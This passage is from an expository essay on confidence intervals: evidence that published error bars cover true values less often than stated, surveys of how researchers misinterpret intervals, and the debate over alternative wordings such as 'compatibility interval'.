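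The sets are small, so the individual figures are rough. In a set of 14, a single surprise is 7 per cent. But nearly all the figures point the same way. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes the exception, measurements of a ratio between two versions of the ohm that should have equalled 1. These were too close together, with only a 1 in 200 chance of so little scatter if the error bars were right. Physicists knew what ratio to expect, which may be why their results agreed so closely.

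Such comparisons show that the error bars were too small, but not why. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had already identified a likely reason. Laboratories often estimate their error from the scatter of repeated observations made under carefully controlled conditions, and an error that affects every observation equally does not show up in that scatter. A model that omits such an error gives intervals that cover the true value less often than stated.

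Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared measurements of the same quantity with each other, in pairs, rather than with an accepted value. If errors are normal, about 5 per cent of pairs should differ by more than 2 combined standard errors.

| Source of measurements | Pairs more than 2 standard errors apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
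| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

In the laboratory comparisons, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a sample of food or an archaeological object, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Their disagreement was the worst in the table, and neither publication bias nor a wish to agree can explain it. Bailey describes how subtle the causes can be. At the LEP collider, nobody realised for five years that electric current leaking from the rails of the local railway into the vacuum pipe was affecting measurements of a particle's mass.

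Comparing pairs of measurements cannot show which one was wrong, so it doesn't give coverage directly. But Bailey also estimated how individual measurements scatter. If they scatter around the true value, his estimates imply that a nominal 95 per cent interval contains that value about 85 per cent of the time in medicine, 86 per cent in particle physics and 70 per cent in the laboratory comparisons. Errors shared by every laboratory would make actual coverage lower. In medicine, some of the disagreement is not error, because trials enrol different patients and the true effect may differ between them.

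van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, asked how coverage depends on the result of a trial. They used 23,551 trials from the database of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Like the clinic that estimates its prior from its patients' results, they worked out the distribution of true effects by removing the random error from the spread of the z-scores. They then simulated a million trials from the estimate and counted how many intervals contained the effect.

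| P-value of the trial | Share of trials | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 30% | 99% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 97% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 94% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 7% | 87% |
| Up to 0.001 | 11% | 89% |

The true effect was inside 89 per cent of the intervals from significant trials and 97 per cent of those from the other trials. This difference comes from selecting for significance among the effects that medical trials study, which are mostly small. The median trial has only a 13 per cent chance of detecting its true effect.

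These figures come close to answering the ex post question. If someone picks a trial at random from the database and its p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, the probability that its interval contains the true effect is 90 per cent. This probability takes the result into account, but it requires a prior, which here comes from the other trials. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), who had earlier studied nearly the same data in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, expected objections from both frequentists and Bayesians. Both might refuse to treat a particular trial as interchangeable with thousands of others, and Bayesians usually have more specific knowledge of the treatment.

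The study assumes that every estimate is unbiased with a normal error of the stated size. Under that assumption, the average coverage in the simulation has to be 95 per cent whatever the quality of the real trials, so the study cannot show whether the trials were sound. Bailey's medical figures suggest that the assumption is too generous. In a talk about the work, *A New Look at P-values for RCTs*, van Zwet (2024) also listed publication bias among its "thorny issues", since the database can include only reported trials.

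Replications test printed results more directly, because researchers repeat a study without knowing how it will turn out. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported in 2015 that the original estimate fell inside the replication's 95 per cent interval in only 47 per cent of cases. This figure would be below 95 per cent even for flawless studies, because both estimates vary. Bailey's measure, which he could calculate for 87 of the pairs, allows for this. In 27 of those pairs, or 31 per cent, the two estimates differed by more than 2 combined standard errors, compared with an expected rate of about 5 per cent.

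Selection must explain part of the gap, since psychology journals had printed the originals mostly because they were significant. Bailey found that selection could not explain the whole gap if errors were normal, because two of the pairs differed by more than 5 standard errors. However, a replication can't show which of the two studies was wrong, and it may have differed from the original in ways that changed the true effect.

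## How researchers read confidence intervals

Readers of a published interval usually cannot see how it reached print or which errors its model leaves out, and many read it in a way that Neyman rejected from the start. When he explained his theory at the US Department of Agriculture in 1937, the economist Milton Friedman interrupted to ask whether being right in a given percentage of cases meant that the true mean had that same probability of lying between the two limits. Neyman replied, as he did in print, that the probability could only be 0 or 1. *Confidence intervals? More like confusion intervals*, a post on the Psychonomic Society's website, recounts the exchange and describes a survey that found the reading Friedman asked about still common among psychologists.

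### Six statements about one interval

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) describe that survey in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. They questioned 120 psychology researchers (PhD students and staff) at three Dutch universities, mostly by going door to door. They also questioned 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference and 34 master's students who had.

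All participants read that a fictional professor had reported a 95 per cent confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4. They then marked six statements true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the report. Hoekstra and colleagues, who regarded all six as false, told participants that all, several or none might be correct.

| Statement, in paraphrase | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
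|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The probability that the true mean is exactly 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The null hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| One can have 95% confidence in a true mean somewhere from 0.1 to 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
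| If we kept repeating the experiment, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 79% | 58% |

First-year students endorsed 3.51 statements on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would endorse 3 on average and reject all six about 1.6 per cent of the time. Eight first-year students (2 per cent) and three researchers (3 per cent) rejected all six, but no master's student did.

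Experience made no visible difference. The correlation between people's rating of their own statistical knowledge and the number of statements they endorsed was 0.04, with a 99 per cent interval from −0.20 to 0.27. The interval is wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction.

Hoekstra and colleagues objected to the first four statements because these give probabilities to a fixed quantity or a hypothesis. They objected to the other two because these apply the 95 per cent to the numbers 0.1 and 0.4, when it belongs to the procedure. They would have accepted the sentence that, if we kept repeating the experiment, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true mean. The last statement in the table is very similar, but it keeps the interval fixed and lets the true mean move. Some of the 58 per cent of researchers who endorsed that statement may have known the right sentence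 and misread this one in a hurry.

### Were the statements false?

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, argued that several of the statements are true on an ordinary reading of "probability". Everybody gives a covered coin a 50 per cent probability of being heads, and Miller and Ulrich took this to mean that people think of a long run of tosses even when asked about one. In the same way, being 95 per cent confident in a claim could mean that it comes from a population of claims of which 95 per cent are accurate, and that nothing else is known about it. They also found such language in textbooks by eminent statisticians, including Morris DeGroot.

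Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that the word "probability" does not cause the trouble. They replaced it with the made-up word "bunkiness" and supposed that an interval from a 95 per cent procedure is 95 per cent bunky. Ten participants with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21 give the professor's interval. But Student's t intervals from samples with a standard deviation above 0.1 contain the true mean more than 95 per cent of the time, whatever the population, so the same interval is both 95 per cent bunky and more than 95 per cent bunky. It also belongs to the intervals from samples with a standard deviation below 0.3, which contain the true mean less than 95 per cent of the time.

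This is the reference class problem again. It shows that no single long-run rate belongs to the interval, but not that everyone who says "95 per cent probability" misunderstands the procedure. Kyburg or Lee could say it deliberately, as could a Bayesian with a flat prior. The 59 per cent of researchers who endorsed the "probability" statement and the 55 per cent who endorsed the "confident" one therefore include an unknown number who hold a defensible view. Strictly, the statements still do not follow from the professor's report, which gave no model or prior.

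Morey and colleagues also checked whether the answers fitted Miller and Ulrich's reading, under which a respondent should accept the first five statements and reject the sixth. Only 7 of the 151 master's students and researchers did so. The group gave 37 of the 64 possible patterns of answers, and the most common, at 11 per cent, was to accept all six statements.

They also found that many people contradicted themselves. Every number between 0.1 and 0.4 is above 0, so anyone who says the mean has a 95 per cent probability of being in that interval must also say it has at least a 95 per cent probability of being above 0. Of those who accepted the claim about the interval, only 51 per cent accepted the claim about 0. Miller and Ulrich's reading cannot explain this contradiction, which remains whatever "probability" means, as long as it means the same thing in both statements.

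Statisticians also disagree about the word "confident". In the comments on Gelman's *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, the mathematician Russell Lyons called the statement correct and quoted a well-known textbook, which uses the word to remind readers that the chances are in the sampling procedure. Gelman answered that it makes no sense to be 95 per cent confident that a parameter lies in an empty interval, though he thought the phrase was fine in many simple problems.

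Gelman returned to the question in *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), siding with Hoekstra and colleagues. Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States. Stephen Douglas could have become the 16th president, but he could not have become Abraham Lincoln, so we cannot always exchange the two expressions even though they refer to the same man. Similarly, "the interval that this procedure gives" and "the interval from 0.1 to 0.4" can refer to the same interval, but a probability that holds for the first description may not hold for the second.

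### Guesses and beliefs

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, criticised the format. All the statements were supposed to be false, and respondents could not answer "I don't know". People who had never heard of a confidence interval had to guess, and each guess of "true" counted as a misinterpretation. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also pointed out that a mean is almost never exactly 0, so a knowledgeable person could call the hypothesis that it is 0 probably wrong without using the interval. This may be why researchers chose that statement most often.

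They repeated the survey with 313 first-year and 158 master's students of psychology in Madrid, adding two statements that they considered correct. The first was that the claim that the mean is inside the professor's interval has a 0.95 probability of being true. The second was that the data are compatible with the true mean lying in that interval. Afterwards they asked the master's students which statements they would rather have skipped. Of the 144 who replied, 18 would have skipped every statement and only 15 would have answered them all.

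The first-year students endorsed the original and the added statements at the same rate, about 65 per cent. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana concluded that these answers reflected a willingness to say yes rather than a misunderstanding. This is convincing, and it means first-year students should not be counted among people who misread intervals. It is a weaker defence of the Dutch researchers, because a researcher who guesses may hold no false belief about confidence intervals but still cannot say what one means.

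The results for the master's students are harder to interpret. The students endorsed the added statements somewhat more readily than the original ones, which García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana took as a sign of understanding. But when the researchers left out the answers that students had called uninformed, endorsement rose for every statement, even the one in which the true mean moves between repetitions, which the researchers agreed was wrong. Hidden knowledge cannot explain the rise for that statement. The first added statement is also nearly the same as the 95 per cent probability claim that Hoekstra and colleagues had marked false, so the same belief would count as correct in one survey and false in the other.

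García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also thought that a knowledgeable person would probably reject the claim about a mean above 0, because the professor had given too little information. This is a mistake for an ordinary interval with equal tails. If the 95 per cent interval starts at 0.1, then 0.1 is also a one-sided 97.5 per cent lower limit, and a limit at 0 has a still higher level. So the contradiction that Morey and colleagues found remains on this reading too.

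### Other fields and countries

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 surveys of how people with some scientific or professional training interpret statistical results. About 12 of the surveys, with more than 5,700 participants, covered confidence intervals.

Two surveys came from China. Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018), in *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, surveyed 362 students and researchers, about 90 per cent of whom endorsed at least one false statement about an interval. Lyu, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, surveyed 1,479 people from many fields. Between 91 and 94 per cent made at least one error, depending on whether the interval in the question included zero. So the problem is not limited to Dutch psychologists. But "at least one error" is a harsh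 measure, since someone guessing whether each of six false statements was true would make at least one error 98 per cent of the time.

Other surveys asked a single question with one correct answer. Among medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing teachers in the United States, between 12 and 46 per cent chose it. Researchers who write such questions do not always agree on the answer. In a Greek survey of medical residents, the best available answer for a relative risk with an interval from 1.10 to 2.45 was that the true value had a 95 per cent likelihood of lying in that range, an answer that Hoekstra and colleagues would have marked wrong.

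Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which a third of the students wrongly thought that all values inside an interval were equally likely. For the interval from 48.08 to 55.92, the likelihood at either end is about 15 per cent of the likelihood in the middle.

Textbooks probably share the blame. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers found in *Improving the interpretation of confidence and credible intervals* that introductory textbooks explain the intervals in very different ways. According to the Psychonomic Society post, 17 of the 23 books they examined gave a definition that amounts to Friedman's reading.

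Lytsy and colleagues saw no obvious decline in misreadings since the debate about failed replications intensified around 2015, but the studies they reviewed are too different to show a trend reliably. Many had low or unknown response rates. People who agree to answer questions about statistics probably know more about the subject than those who refuse, so the true error rates may be higher.

### Where the next result will fall

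A separate mistake is to expect 95 per cent of repeated studies to give a mean inside the first study's interval. Geoff Cumming and colleagues found this belief in a 2004 survey of 263 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals. Cumming and Robert Maillardet explained in 2006 that the correct figure is about 83 per cent when the two studies are the same size.

Let M₁ and M₂ be the means from the two studies, each normally distributed around μ with standard error s. The first interval is M₁ ± 1.96s, so it contains M₂ if the two means are less than 1.96s apart. Both means vary, so the variance of their difference is s² + s², and its standard deviation is √2 × s. Writing Z for a standard normal quantity, the probability is

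P( |Z| < 1.96/√2 ) = P( |Z| < 1.386 ) = 0.834.

The interval was wide enough to allow for the error in one mean, and this comparison involves the errors in two.

The 83 per cent figure is an average over all possible first studies. For any one interval, the share of repeat studies whose means fall inside it depends on how far the first study's mean was from the true mean. The four samples of 25 pupils drawn when the true mean score was 50 show how much this share varies.

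| Sample mean | Interval | Contains the true mean of 50? | Share of repeated studies with a mean inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.1 | 45.18 to 53.02 | Yes | 93% |
| 52.0 | 48.08 to 55.92 | Yes | 83% |
| 47.5 | 43.58 to 51.42 | Yes | 76% |
| 54.3 | 50.38 to 58.22 | No | 42% |

A researcher who wants a range for the next mean needs a prediction interval, which is √2 times as wide as the confidence interval if the second study is the same size as the first. With a sample mean of 52, it runs from 46.46 to 57.54, and such ranges contain the next mean in 95 per cent of pairs of studies. If the second study tested 100 pupils, its mean would fall inside the original confidence interval 92 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches 95 per cent as the second study grows. The 47 per cent that the Open Science Collaboration reported for psychology should therefore be compared with about 83 per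 cent, not 95, if each replication was the same size as the original.

The same factor of √2 misleads people who compare two groups by eye. In a 2005 survey of 473 authors, Sarah Belia and colleagues found that researchers made systematic errors when they adjusted two intervals until the difference between the means was just significant. If two independent groups have 95 per cent intervals of equal width that just touch, their means are 3.92 standard errors apart, which is 2.77 times the standard error of the difference, and the p-value is about 0.006. When the p-value is 0.05, the intervals overlap by more than a quarter of their width.

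### Other words for the same interval

Several statisticians have proposed new wordings in the hope of preventing these misreadings. The table applies four of them to the test scores.

| Wording | What the researcher would say |
|---|---|
| Long run | A method that captures the true mean in 95% of samples gave 48.08 to 55.92 |
| Compatibility | Under our model, a test at the 5% level finds the data compatible with means from 48.08 to 55.92 |
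| Uncertainty | The uncertainty interval for the mean is 48.08 to 55.92 |
| Forecast | Our forecast that the interval from 48.08 to 55.92 contains the mean is 95% |

Hoekstra and colleagues recommend the long-run sentence, and no school disputes it. Miller and Ulrich complained that it does not summarise what the sample revealed, which is what a reader wants to know. Researchers who use it often add their own interpretation. Morgan (2024), in *Alternative to the statistical mass confusion of testing for "no effect"*, urges cell biologists to report confidence intervals and stresses that 95 per cent is not the probability that an individual interval is right. He then says that, if the model and experiment are good, it is reasonable to think of the effect as lying within the interval, while accepting that this will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. This is close to Neyman's advice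 to act as though the interval contains the true value.

Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane recommended the name "compatibility interval" in 2019. The name rests on Neyman's second way of building an interval, which keeps each value that a test would not reject, so it describes the data in hand and needs no prior. Zad Rafi and Greenland suggested in 2020 that researchers also convert p-values into "surprise", measured in coin tosses. The p-value for a mean of 48.08 is 0.05, about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin. For a mean of 50 it is 0.32, less surprising than two heads in a row.

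The compatibility wording helps explain some awkward intervals. When a low reading gives physicists an empty interval, the data are compatible with none of the values the model allows. But "compatible" depends on the test behind the interval, which readers may not notice. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana give an example with 50 observations, a mean of 101.71 and a standard deviation of 9.07. The one-sided 95 per cent interval runs from 99.56 to infinity, so it includes 150, which is more than 37 standard errors above the sample mean. They used the example to argue against the word "plausible", but the same problem applies to "compatible". Morey and colleagues add that a test's failure to reject a value does not make the value reasonable.

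Gelman prefers "uncertainty interval", partly because it is odd that a wider confidence interval means less confidence about the value. Greenland objected that the new name could still hide errors that the calculation leaves out, such as bias. Bailey's comparisons of published measurements suggest that many intervals do leave out such errors, which supports Greenland's objection. However, the name "confidence interval" can hide them too.

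Lee's description of confidence as a forecast gives readers the number they want, but it is also the wording they are most likely to mistake for a probability that accounts for everything known about the mean. A researcher who used it would have to explain that the 95 per cent is only the best forecast that ignores the data.

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these wordings changes what readers understand or decide. The studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed include no such test. The closest is the "compatible" statement in the Madrid survey, which measured only whether students accepted the word.

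The evidence is better on whether to show an interval or a significance test. Fiona Fidler found that 39 per cent of Australian students read a non-significant test result as "no effect", compared with 13 per cent when they saw an interval. Mark Coulson and colleagues gave researchers two studies with similar results, only one of which was significant. Of the researchers who saw intervals, 95 per cent of those who did not mention significance recognised that the studies agreed, compared with 40 per cent of those who did mention it. The researchers chose for themselves how to interpret the intervals, so the gap may reflect differences between the people. In an experiment by Rink Hoekstra and colleagues, 66 PhD students made fewer errors with intervals than with tests, but with intervals their belief more often dropped suddenly at the threshold of significance.
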